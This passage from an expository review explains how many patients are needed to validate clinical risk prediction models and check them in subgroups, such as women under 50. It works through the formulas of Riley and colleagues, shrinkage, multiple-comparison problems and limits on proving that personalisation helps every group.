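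Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied published sample-size methods to three case studies and found that machine learning needed, on average, five to ten times as much data as regression. For a regression model with ten predictors and an event risk of 6.3%, the estimates ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients, depending on the method and the performance target. Two programs with the same target for the calibration slope gave 940 and 3,510 patients. These estimates are more useful for ruling out a dataset that is far too small than for setting an exact number.

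Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility*, report that most studies of AI-based prediction models in healthcare give no reason for their sample size and that many use datasets too small to build or test a model.

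## How many patients are needed to check a model in one group

In external validation, the main uncertainty comes from the new sample rather than the data used to build the model. Researchers need enough events in each group to tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one, but the best-known rules for validation set a minimum number of events only for the whole dataset, as does the rule of ten events per predictor.

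### The rules of 100 and 200 events

The usual advice is to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. It comes from a 2005 study by Vergouwe and others of how many events a statistical test needs to detect a given change in performance, such as a drop in the c-statistic. *External Validation Study of First Trimester Obstetric Prediction Models (Expect Study I)* is a typical application. The researchers assumed that each pregnancy complication would affect at least 4% of women, so they needed about 2,500 women and aimed for 2,750 to allow for dropouts.

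In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied how close estimates of a model's performance come to their true values at different sample sizes. They used the records of over two million British patients and six models, including QRISK2 and a Framingham equation for each sex. For each model they drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from five events to 1,000. With 50 events, the average c-statistic was within 0.1% of its true value and the average calibration slope within 2%. The 95% intervals for the c-statistic contained the true value 95% of the time only once samples had about 200 events. They therefore recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

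As in model development, a good average over many samples does not guarantee a good result in any one of them. QRISK2 overestimated risk in women whose predicted risk was high, and even samples with 1,000 events did not show the full size of the error.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validation studies that varied in event rate and in the spread of estimated risks. When half the patients had the event and risks varied widely, the interval for the c-statistic with 100 events was 0.14 wide on average, for example from 0.68 to 0.82. Estimates of calibration were often imprecise even with 200 events. Precision also depended on the spread of estimated risks, which an event count doesn't measure.

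Riley and colleagues drew repeated calibration curves for the covid-19 model, again assuming that its estimates were correct. At most levels of risk, the curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points with 100 events, 15 to 20 with 200, 5 to 15 with 408, and 5 to 10 with 918. They considered 408 events a sensible target because more than doubling the sample would reduce the spread only a little.

Reviewers still use the older rule. *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction* rated two of four validation studies at high risk of bias because they had fewer than 100 events or fewer than 1,000 patients.

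### Formulas for four measures

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaces the rules with a calculation for each measure. Researchers choose how wide an interval they can accept, convert that width to a standard error (SE), and find the number of patients N that gives that SE. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

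For the O/E ratio, with φ for the proportion of patients who have the event, the formula from the first section becomes

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE(ln O/E)²)

For the calibration slope β, the calculation uses three averages over all patients: A is the average of p(1 − p), B the average of LP × p(1 − p), and C the average of LP² × p(1 − p). If the model is well calibrated, then

N = A / (SE(β)² × (AC − B²))

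The slope is easier to estimate when patients differ more in risk, just as the slope of a line is easier to estimate from points that are far apart. When events are rare and LP follows a normal distribution with a moderate standard deviation s, the formula simplifies to roughly

events needed ≈ 1 / (s² × SE(β)²)

In the earlier example, s was 1.2 across all ages and 0.69 at a single age. An interval of 0.85 to 1.15 then takes about 120 events across all ages and about 360 at one age, so a narrow age band needs more events than the whole population for the same precision.

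The formula for the c-statistic, c, is

SE(c)² = c(1 − c) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − c)/(2 − c) + c/(1 + c))] / (N²φ(1 − φ))

The number of patients, N, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so researchers find it by trying different values. Riley and colleagues advise assuming a lower c-statistic than the published one when a validation covers only women or only older patients.

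For net benefit, they use a formula by Marsh and others for the standardised version, which is net benefit divided by φ and has a maximum of 1. With threshold t and w = ((1 − φ)/φ) × t/(1 − t),

N = [sens(1 − sens)/φ + w² × spec(1 − spec)/(1 − φ) + w² × (1 − spec)²/(φ(1 − φ))] / SE²

where sens and spec are sensitivity and specificity. The three terms reflect uncertainty about sensitivity, specificity and the event rate.

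The minimum sample size for the study is the largest of the four results. Riley and colleagues applied the formulas to a ten-predictor model that estimates the risk of a mechanical heart valve failing within about a year. In the development data, 56 of 3,118 patients (1.8%) had a valve failure.

| Measure | Assumed value | Target 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.62 | 909 | 16 |
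| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
| c-statistic | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 5,125 | 92 |
| Standardised net benefit at 8% | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 | 6,443 | 116 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 9,835 | 177 |

The calibration slope determines the required sample size, as Riley and colleagues expect it usually will. Estimating the O/E ratio takes only 16 events because they accept a very wide confidence interval for it. A ratio of 1.62 would mean a real risk of 2.9% instead of the predicted 1.8%, which they consider a small difference in absolute terms.

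The minimum number of patients for the slope depends heavily on the assumed spread of risks. It fell to 4,555 when Riley and colleagues used a normal distribution that looked similar to the published one but was wider, and rose to 17,049 when they worked out the spread from the c-statistic alone. The formula itself seems sound, because simulation gives nearly the same answer. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the formula gave 2,407 patients, and Snell and colleagues found 2,430 by simulating whole studies.

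These are minimums for the whole population. In a simulated validation of the valve model with 9,835 patients, the slope was precise, but subgroup O/E ratios were still fairly imprecise. A group with 15% of the 177 events would have about 27 events, which gives an interval of roughly 0.69 to 1.46 around a ratio of 1.00.

### Women under 50

Suppose that women under 50 are 15% of a cohort and 2% of them have the event during follow-up. To estimate their O/E ratio with an interval of 0.80 to 1.25, the standard error of its logarithm must be ln(1.25)/1.96, or 0.114. The formula then gives

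N = 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.114²) ≈ 3,800 women

About 76 of the women would have the event. Because the women are 15% of the cohort, the cohort needs about 25,000 patients. Because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many events, a narrower interval of 0.90 to 1.11 needs about 340. That requires about 17,000 women and a cohort of about 113,000.

For the other measures, the table also assumes that the model is well calibrated, that the linear predictor (LP) follows a normal distribution and that the c-statistic in this group is 0.70.

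| Measure in women under 50 | Target 95% interval | Events | Women | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.80 to 1.25 | 76 | 3,800 | 25,000 |
| c-statistic | 0.65 to 0.75 | 106 | 5,300 | 35,000 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 to 1.15 | 330 | 16,500 | 110,000 |
| O/E ratio | 0.90 to 1.11 | 340 | 17,000 | 113,000 |
| Net benefit at a 7.5% threshold | Entirely above 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 330,000 |

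Estimating net benefit requires the most data because few women in this group are near the threshold. Under these assumptions, only 1.4% have an estimated risk of 7.5% or more. Using the model instead of treating nobody would gain the equivalent of 0.3 true positives per 1,000 women, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Precision matters most near the threshold. Suppose a woman has an estimated risk of 7% and the group's ratio applies to her. If the interval for that ratio is 0.80 to 1.25, her real risk could be anywhere from 5.6% to 8.8%, so we could not tell whether it is above the 7.5% threshold.

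A study that follows the rule of 100 events could still have too few women under 50 to check the model in that group. If the overall risk in the cohort is 8%, 100 events correspond to 1,250 patients, including about 190 women under 50, of whom about four have the event. With four observed and four expected events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected events would be about 0.38 to 2.64, so the model could be overestimating or underestimating these women's risk by a factor of more than two.

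Researchers interested only in this group can recruit 3,800 such women or combine records from several hospitals or studies. Either is far cheaper than following 25,000 people.

The numbers also hold only if the data are complete. If 5% of outcomes or predictors were missing, Riley and colleagues would raise a target of 949 patients to 999. They recommend simulation for outcomes that develop over ten years, when many patients leave the study early, because no simple formula exists.

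### Comparing two groups takes more data

A precise ratio for women does not by itself show that the model works differently in women and men. The comparison uses the ratio of the two O/E ratios, and the variances of the two logarithms add up:

SE² = (1 − φ₁)/O₁ + (1 − φ₂)/O₂

where O₁ and O₂ are the events in each group. With 76 events in each of two groups at 2% risk, each group's interval is 0.80 to 1.25, but the interval for the comparison is 0.73 to 1.37. To narrow it to 0.80 to 1.25, each group needs about 150 events. That is 300 events in total, four times as many as for describing one group.

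The comparison requires fewer extra patients if the other group has more events. If men under 50 are also 15% of the cohort and have a risk of 4%, comparing them with women under 50 requires a cohort of about 37,500 for an interval of that width, up from 25,000 for the women alone.

Even with this cohort, if the women's O/E ratio is really 0.80 times the men's, the interval for the ratio of the two would exclude 1.00 only about half the time. A study would need about 77,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

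Riley and colleagues advise against choosing a sample size by the chance of a significant result, because a study can produce a significant result and still give an imprecise estimate. The calculation is still useful for checking whether a study had any real chance of detecting a difference that its authors say does not exist.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a model is perfectly calibrated in 20 separate groups and researchers test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 76 events in each group, the highest of the 20 O/E ratios would average about 1.24 and the lowest about 0.81. Someone who reported only the worst group would typically report an error of about a fifth or more, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

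A simple correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of groups. For 20 groups, this widens each interval by about half, so keeping the interval at 0.80 to 1.25 takes about 180 events per group instead of 76. For women under 50, that requires a cohort of 60,000. Researchers need fewer events if they name in advance a few groups where they have a medical reason to expect a problem, and check only those.

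Researchers can also search for groups in one part of the data and check them in another. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) does this with decision trees that split patients into groups where a model for the risk of death performs unusually well or badly. In the GUSTO data, performance in these groups generally agreed between independent parts of the data, and a minimum group size of 50 patients was a practical compromise between keeping results stable and retaining small groups. However, a group of 50 patients with a 10% risk would have only about five deaths, so its performance estimate is imprecise even when results agree across many such groups.

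The intervals become unreliable in very small groups. With four observed and four expected events, an exact method gives an interval of about 0.27 to 2.56, while the formula gives 0.38 to 2.64. With no events, the formula gives no interval. The c-statistic can mislead even more. Collins and colleagues found a published validation that had only one event and reported a c-statistic of 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The interval has no width because the one patient with the event happened to rank above everyone else, which left no variation from which to estimate the uncertainty.

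A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that a model is fair. Suppose that 1,000 women under 50 have 20 events and the model overestimates their risk, with a true O/E ratio of 0.80. A test would detect this error only about one time in six.

Showing that the model is accurate enough takes more patients than estimating the ratio, because the whole interval must lie within limits that researchers set in advance. With limits of 0.80 and 1.25, 76 events are too few, because the interval fits only if the observed ratio is almost exactly 1.00. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, an 80% chance of an interval within these limits requires about 207 events, 10,300 women under 50 and a cohort of 69,000.

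### An audit of 158 groups in intensive care

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, September 2026) is an audit that shows how these problems combine. It compares two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression, both trained on 39,046 intensive care admissions in Boston. The main test used 50,650 other admissions, from Boston and from a database of 208 US hospitals, and covered 158 groups defined in advance by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis.

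The audit ranked groups by an index that combines the gap between the two models' c-statistics with the group's death rate π:

V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS, where D = gap/0.30 and S = 1 − exp(−3π)

The index is high when the models differ in how well they rank patients in a group where many die. It does not measure calibration, and the death rate alone can raise it. For example, a group with a 20% death rate scores 0.11 even if the two models have the same c-statistic.

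| Group | Patients | Index (95% interval) | Enough data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac patients aged 80 and over | 581 | 0.307 (0.218–0.397) | No |
| Cardiac patients aged 65 to 79 | 1,302 | 0.210 (0.157–0.264) | No |
| Male cardiac patients | 2,168 | 0.199 (0.160–0.238) | No |
| All cardiac patients | 3,386 | 0.193 (0.163–0.223) | Yes |

Cardiac patients aged 80 and over ranked highest, with an index above the audit's priority limit of 0.25. But the interval for the index extended below the limit, and the group was too small to meet the audit's standard of statistical power, so it did not meet the full rule for high priority. No other group met it, before or after correction for multiple comparisons. Nine groups had a gap between the c-statistics that was reliably above 0.05, but only the broadest, all cardiac patients, had enough data.

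Groups defined by more characteristics were less likely to have enough data. The data were sufficient for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. An audit of older women with heart disease would involve three characteristics (age, sex and diagnosis).

The ranking was also unstable. Adu Bonsu found a correlation of only 0.03 between it and a ranking of the same groups by the c-statistic gap in a separate set of patients. This could be partly because the index includes the death rate and the second ranking does not. Still, a hospital should not use such a ranking to choose which group to investigate without first checking it in new data.

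When the audit included five models instead of two, the number of groups in which at least one pair of models had a gap above the limit rose from nine to 67, partly because there were more pairs to compare.

In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true gap, the procedure reported a gap 61% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicted. The simulations matched the theory better with about 200 or more patients. The 95% intervals for the index contained the true value 91% of the time with ten patients and about 95% of the time with 100 or more. Adu Bonsu warns that finding no high-priority groups is not evidence that the models agree.

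Comparing predicted with observed deaths gives a clearer result. In the tenth of cardiac patients it rated at highest risk, the random forest predicted a death rate of 44.6%, and 54.3% died. Logistic regression predicted 25.1% for its own highest tenth, and 40.4% died. With 339 patients in each tenth, the O/E ratios are 1.22 (1.10 to 1.34) for the random forest and 1.61 (1.41 to 1.83) for logistic regression, so both models clearly underestimated risk in these patients. The index does not show this error because it depends only on ranking and the death rate.

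### Shrinking a group's estimate towards the others

When more data are out of reach, researchers can also apply shrinkage to measures of performance, such as a group's O/E ratio. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, describe a standard form of it, which survey statisticians developed for small areas:

shrunken estimate = γ × group estimate + (1 − γ) × overall estimate

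γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true values between groups, and d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. When a group has fewer events, d is larger and the group's own data get less weight.

Suppose 1,000 women under 50 have 20 events where the model predicted 13.3, so their O/E ratio is 1.50, while the ratio for all patients is 1.00. The sampling variance of the log ratio, d, is 0.98/20, or 0.049. If the standard deviation of true log ratios across groups, σ, is 0.15, then about 95% of groups have true ratios between 0.75 and 1.34. The weight on the women's own ratio, γ, is then 0.0225/0.0715, or 0.31, and their shrunken ratio is exp(0.31 × ln 1.50), or 1.14. With 340 events and the same O/E ratio, γ would be 0.89 and the shrunken ratio would be 1.43.

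The interval narrows from 0.97–2.32 to 0.89–1.45 because the assumption about other groups adds information. In this example, it adds as much as about 44 events would, more than twice the number in the women's own data.

The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which researchers have to estimate or assume:

| Assumed σ | Weight on the women's own data | Shrunken O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.02 |
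| 0.15 | 31% | 1.14 |
| 0.30 | 65% | 1.30 |

A validation study with two sexes and four age bands has only eight groups for estimating σ, so the data may not be enough to distinguish between these values.

Shrinkage also assumes that the small group resembles the others apart from random differences. Kawano and colleagues note that this assumption does the most damage in small groups when it is wrong, because their estimates borrow the most from other groups. The assumption that sampling errors are normally distributed is also weakest in small groups.

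Shrinking the ratio can therefore hide a real problem. If the women's true ratio is 1.50, a woman with an estimated risk of 6% has a real risk of 9%, above a threshold of 7.5%. Correcting her estimate with the shrunken ratio gives 6.8%, so she stays below the threshold. This is most likely when the group differs for a specific reason, for example because the model leaves out pregnancy complications, which raise risk only in women. Shrinking towards women of neighbouring ages would then make more sense than shrinking towards all patients.

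Across many groups, shrunken estimates are usually closer to the truth than raw ones. They are less suitable for ruling out harm, because the method assumes that an unusual result is probably due to chance. Researchers should therefore also report the raw ratio and its interval. In this example, the raw interval extends to 2.32, which shows that a serious error is possible, while the shrunken interval extends only to 1.45.

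### Using predictions where outcomes are expensive to check

Sometimes a group has enough patients but few reliable outcomes, for instance because experts have reviewed only some of the medical records. Prediction-assisted estimates combine the reviewed records with a cheaper measure that exists for everyone, such as diagnosis codes:

estimate = average of the cheap measure in everyone + average of (reviewed outcome − cheap measure) in the reviewed sample

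Suppose that codes record heart attacks in 2.0% of 5,000 women. Experts review a random sample of 500 and find 12 heart attacks, including eight that the codes recorded and four that the codes missed. The sample alone gives a rate of 12/500, or 2.4%, with an interval from 1.1% to 3.7%. Adding the missed 4/500, or 0.8%, to the 2.0% from the codes gives a combined estimate of 2.8%, with an interval from about 2.0% to 3.6%. Without the codes, experts would have to review about three times as many records to get the same precision.

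Errors in the codes reduce the gain in precision but don't bias the estimate, because the second term corrects for them. This correction requires that the reviewed sample be random or that researchers know each patient's chance of selection. In practice, though, doctors tend to review records that already look suspicious.

Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when selection depends on the outcome, using people's ratings of their conversations with AI systems. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others, then treated the sample as random. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed but the bias persisted, and the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should.

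The evidence for this method comes from evaluations of AI systems, where smoothing the prediction-assisted estimates across categories further improved their accuracy. The same calculations apply to clinical outcomes, but they cannot increase the number of events in a group. If a group has 20 events and experts have already checked every outcome, the method adds no information.

### Bayesian sample sizes and the value of more data

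The formulas of Riley and colleagues require a fixed guess for the model's performance, which is what a validation study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace the guess with a probability distribution that expresses current knowledge. A computer draws possible values for the event rate, c-statistic and calibration from this distribution, simulates a validation study for each draw, and records the width of the study's confidence intervals. Researchers can then choose a sample size that meets their target width on average, or one that meets it with a probability of, say, 90%.

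Their example is a validation of the covid-19 model in London, based on its performance in eight other UK regions.

| Goal | Patients |
|---|---|
| Calibration slope, conventional formula | 1,056 |
| Calibration slope, target met on average | 1,064 |
| Calibration slope, target met with 90% probability | 1,181 |
| O/E ratio, target met with 90% probability | 522 |
| Best strategy at a 20% threshold identified with 90% probability | 306 |

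The last row concerns the decision itself. At a given threshold, doctors can use the model, treat everyone or treat nobody, and the study should identify the option with the highest net benefit. A related calculation, the expected value of sample information, measures how much net benefit the study would add:

value = expected net benefit of the choice made after the study − expected net benefit of the best choice now

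A study has almost no value if it would almost certainly confirm the current choice, however imprecise the estimates are. In the covid-19 example, increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 patients would bring an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore recommend 522 patients, less than half the number needed to estimate the calibration slope precisely.

This recommendation assumes that London resembles the other regions. The same calculation works within subgroups, but it is harder to defend assuming such similarity there. A model's performance across all patients is weak evidence about its performance in women under 50, so the starting distribution for them should be wider, unless earlier studies reported results for women of that age. If the distribution is too narrow, researchers would conclude from the calculation that a study is unnecessary for the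 group about which least is known.

The full version multiplies the value per patient by the number of future patients and subtracts the cost of the study. For women under 50, even the small gain of 0.3 true positives per 1,000 adds up to about 300 across a million women, so a large validation study could be worthwhile. For a group of 10,000 patients with the same gain per person, the total would be only three, and little or no further data collection would probably be worthwhile. Deciding this way is efficient for the population as a whole, but it gives people less trustworthy estimates because their group is small. Anyone who thinks every group is entitled to a minimum level of accuracy would also have to set a target for precision in each group.

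## Testing whether adding sex and age to a model helps every group

External validation checks one model at a time, so researchers deciding whether to include sex and age have to compare models with and without these variables in the same patients. A model that includes them can be badly calibrated for women over 75 and still be better for those women than the model that leaves them out.

### Two conditions for every group

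Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call the fair use of characteristics such as sex and age. Let h₀ be the generic model, fitted without these characteristics, and h the personalised model, fitted with them. R_g is the average error in group g, and h(g) stands for the personalised predictions made with that group's sex and age. For every group g and every other group g′, the conditions are

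R_g(h(g)) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h(g)) ≤ R_g(h(g′))

The first condition means that each group does at least as well with the personalised model as with the generic one. The second means that no group would get better predictions if the records listed its members under another sex or age. Both conditions fail for the young women in the earlier artificial example. The generic model was right about all of them, but the personalised model would have been right only if the records had listed them as old men.

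Checking the conditions requires only one extra model but many comparisons. With six groups, the first condition requires six comparisons and the second requires 30.

Suriyakumar and colleagues justify the conditions partly by consent, since people have no reason to disclose information that makes their predictions worse. This argument is strong for HIV status or a biopsy result but weaker for sex and age, which the doctor already knows. So for sex and age, the conditions are mainly a check on accuracy.

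Suriyakumar and colleagues mainly measure error as the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions. This treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a risk threshold of 50%. Few people have a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 50%, so two cardiovascular models could have nearly the same error rate and still give very different estimates around a 7.5% threshold. For risk estimates, they recommend a measure of calibration instead.

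### The sleep apnoea model, group by group

Adding sex and age to the sleep apnoea model raised the error in two of the six groups. The last column shows the published error rates as numbers of patients.

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | About 5 fewer |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | 1 or 2 more |
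| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | About 4 fewer |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | About 1 fewer |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | About 3 more |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | About 5 fewer |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | About 11 fewer |

The increases among women over 60 and men under 30 could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test, which Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend for comparing error rates, uses only the patients about whom the two models disagree. Suppose the models disagreed about three of the older women and the generic model was right each time. If neither model were better, the probability of this would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Any further disagreements would have to cancel out to produce the same increase, which would make the evidence weaker.

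### Results in patients left out of the training data

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested logistic regression models on a fifth of the patients in six clinical datasets. In five of the datasets, the group characteristics were sex and age. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained when the group characteristics were added. A negative number means more errors.

| Outcome | Patients in dataset | All patients | Best group | Worst group | Worst group, with a term for each combination of sex and age |
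|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, many US hospitals | 1,341 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, Boston | 5,289 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −6.8 | −9.9 |
| Death in intensive care | 25,366 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In four of the five datasets, adding sex and age slightly increased the overall error in new patients. In three datasets, no group gained. But the largest losses are in the smallest datasets, where they may be due to chance. A fifth of the apnoea patients is about 230 people, including roughly ten men under 30 and 25 women over 60. A loss of 9.6 points is about one patient in a group of ten, or two or three in a group of 25. With random forests and neural networks, the worst-off apnoea group lost about 4.5 points.

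Suriyakumar and colleagues report a statistically significant violation of the conditions for error rates in four of the six datasets. They say their test starts by assuming no harm, but the inequalities printed in the paper express the opposite assumption. They used a 10% significance level. If that level applied to each comparison separately, six independent groups with no real harm would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm for the first condition alone.

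They also report significant violations for the c-statistic in five of the six datasets, but these are too small to matter. In every dataset except the one with 181 patients, the largest loss was 0.001 or less. A single term for sex adds the same amount to every woman's score, so it cannot change how the model ranks women among themselves. Any change in ranking within a group must come from small shifts in the other weights.

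### Missing interactions, and what else can go wrong

Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute much of the harm to missing interactions, since adding one term for sex and one for age gives every other predictor the same weight for everyone. They prove that the harm cannot occur in the training data if the personalised model performs as well in each group as the best model of the same type for that group alone.

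The last column of the table partly tests this explanation. Adding a term for each combination of sex and age lets these two characteristics interact with each other, but not with the other predictors. In the large intensive care dataset, this reduced the worst loss from 2.5 points to 0.4, as expected if missing interactions caused the loss. It made little difference in the apnoea data and increased the worst loss in the small heart disease dataset. In the cardiogenic shock data from many hospitals, it removed a violation in older men but created one in older women. Missing interactions therefore explain some of the losses, but chance and interactions with other predictors remain possible causes.

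Choosing between models by their overall error can also cause harm. In another artificial example, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests, and the generic model makes 20 errors in each of two groups. With the first test, the personalised model makes 20 errors in group A and 5 in group B. With the second, it makes 10 in group A and 20 in group B. A developer who wants the fewest errors picks the first test (25 errors against 30), which leaves group A no better off than under the generic model.

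When samples are small, chance can also make a personalised model less accurate for a group than a generic one. Suppose that 52% of a group have the outcome, but only 60 of its 125 patients in the training data do. A personalised model with no other information about the group would predict "no outcome" for all of its members and be wrong about 52% of them, while a generic model that predicted the outcome for everyone would be wrong about 48%. In about one in three samples of this size, fewer than half the patients would have the outcome.

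### How many patients it takes to prove a benefit for every group

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain that any group receives:

benefit = smallest value, over all groups g, of R_g(h₀) − R_g(h(g))

A researcher then tests the hypothesis that at least one group gains nothing or loses against the hypothesis that every group gains at least ε. This reverses the burden of proof, because each group is assumed not to benefit until the data show that it does.

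Their proof uses two situations that are hard to tell apart. In one, no group gains or loses. In the other, a single group loses accuracy, and nobody knows which one. The same limit applies to proving a gain, because a gain is as hard to detect as a loss of the same size. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the result and extended it to other kinds of outcome. With d groups of m patients each and yes-or-no predictions, they show that in the worst case the error probability of any test is at least

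½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (2√d))

If this must not exceed v, and d = 2^k, solving for m gives the minimum group size:

m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

- m is the number of patients needed in each group.
- k is the number of yes-or-no characteristics, which divide patients into 2^k groups.
- ε is the gain to be proved in every group, so 0.01 means one percentage point of accuracy.
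- v is the highest acceptable error probability, averaged over two mistakes: announcing a benefit for every group when one has none, and missing a real benefit. Tossing a coin gives 0.5.

For sex and two age bands, k is 2. With a required gain of ε = 0.01 and v = 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of ln 5 / ln 1.0001, or about 16,000 patients per group and 64,000 across the four groups. The size of the gain affects this minimum much more than the number of groups does. Doubling the number of groups to eight raises it to about 22,000 per group, while doubling the required gain to 0.02 lowers it to about 4,000.

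Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that if a model used 19 yes-or-no characteristics, which create 524,288 groups, even data on 8 billion people could not reliably verify a one-point gain for every group. Cornelis and colleagues lowered the number of characteristics to 17. The older proof used a group that loses 2ε instead of ε, and the larger loss is easier to detect.

### How realistic the minimum is

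The 16,000 figure assumes an extreme case where the two models make different predictions for every patient, so exactly one is right for each patient. Real models with and without sex and age share most of their predictors and usually agree. If they disagree on a share q of patients, ε² in the derivation becomes ε²/q. With q = 0.1, the minimum falls to about 1,600 per group.

Cornelis and colleagues also give a formula for gains that follow a normal distribution with variance σ²:

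m = (σ²/ε²) × ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²)

For yes-or-no predictions, σ² is roughly q, so this formula also gives about 1,600. In the apnoea data, the net changes total about 20 of the 1,152 patients, so q could be as low as 2%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case limits are conservative. In their experiments on real datasets, the errors in estimating the benefit were only slightly smaller than the worst case.

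No test is reliable in the worst case with fewer patients than the minimum, but reaching the minimum does not make a particular test reliable. An ordinary test needs several times the minimum. The last column below gives the number of patients needed per group for a test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit for all four groups and an 80% chance of detecting one when each group gains exactly the required amount.

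| Gain required in every group | Minimum, models disagree about everyone | Minimum, models disagree about a tenth | Ordinary test, models disagree about a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,000 | 1,600 | 10,600 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 400 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 640 | 65 | 420 |

This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, unlike a search for harmed groups, because it shows a benefit only if all four groups pass.

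Cornelis and colleagues use a simpler rule, concluding that there is a benefit when the smallest observed gain is at least ε. It works badly when the true gains are close to ε. If all four groups truly gain exactly ε, each has an even chance of an observed gain above ε, so all four pass only about one time in 16, however many patients there are. A cut-off between 0 and ε avoids this problem.

These numbers understate how hard a test is when groups are unequal in size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the harmed group may be the smallest one, where a loss is hardest to detect.

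Real samples can be far too small to test whether a model helps every group, as in a heart disease dataset used by Cornelis and colleagues. The gains they report by sex and age correspond to 91 test patients, including only seven women aged 45 or under. The personalised model correctly classified three more older men and one more younger man, with no net change among women. They calculate that no test could reliably detect gains smaller than 11.6 points in this sample. That figure matches the older formula. The newer formula gives about 23 points, or about 7 if the models disagree about a tenth of patients.

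### Length of stay in intensive care

Cornelis and colleagues' main example uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained neural networks to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, or how long the stay would be. The personalised versions added age and race, not sex, so the results concern age groups only in combination with race. They set the required gain at ε = 0.002 and the acceptable error at 25%.

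| Group | Test patients | Gain in accuracy, stay over three days (points) | Reduction in squared error, length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 | 0.0021 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 | 0.0023 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | 0.0108 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 | 0.0212 |

(The patient numbers are for the yes-or-no prediction and differ slightly for length of stay, which the researchers rescaled to a variance of 1.)

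Younger non-white patients lost the most when the model predicted a yes-or-no outcome and gained the most when it predicted length of stay. Adding the same characteristics to a model can therefore appear to harm or help a group, depending on how researchers define the outcome.

For the yes-or-no outcome, Cornelis and colleagues found that any test would have an error probability above 40%. With these group sizes, their formula gives 49%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure falls to 45% if the models disagree about only a tenth of patients, so the conclusion does not depend on the extreme case. A sample of 13,337 patients is too small to prove a gain of 0.2 points in every group.

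They also conclude that nobody can test whether personalisation helps or harms in these data. This conclusion is too strong, because the result applies only to effects of about 0.2 points. For an effect of two points, the formula gives a minimum error of about 15%, which does not rule out a useful test. The loss among younger non-white patients is 15 people out of 696. If the models disagreed about a tenth of these patients, a loss this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of harm, but it is weaker than it looks because this group had the worst result of the four.

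### Why continuous measures can be easier to test

For length of stay, the minimum error was below 5%, and Cornelis and colleagues concluded that every group benefited. A continuous outcome can be easier to test because a small improvement in an estimate slightly reduces the error for many patients. A yes-or-no prediction changes only when a patient's estimated risk crosses the threshold, and then the error changes by a whole unit. The difficulty of the test depends on the size of the average gain relative to how much the gain varies between patients.

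The figure of 5% is less reassuring than it seems, however. The gains followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and for this case Cornelis and colleagues give the formula

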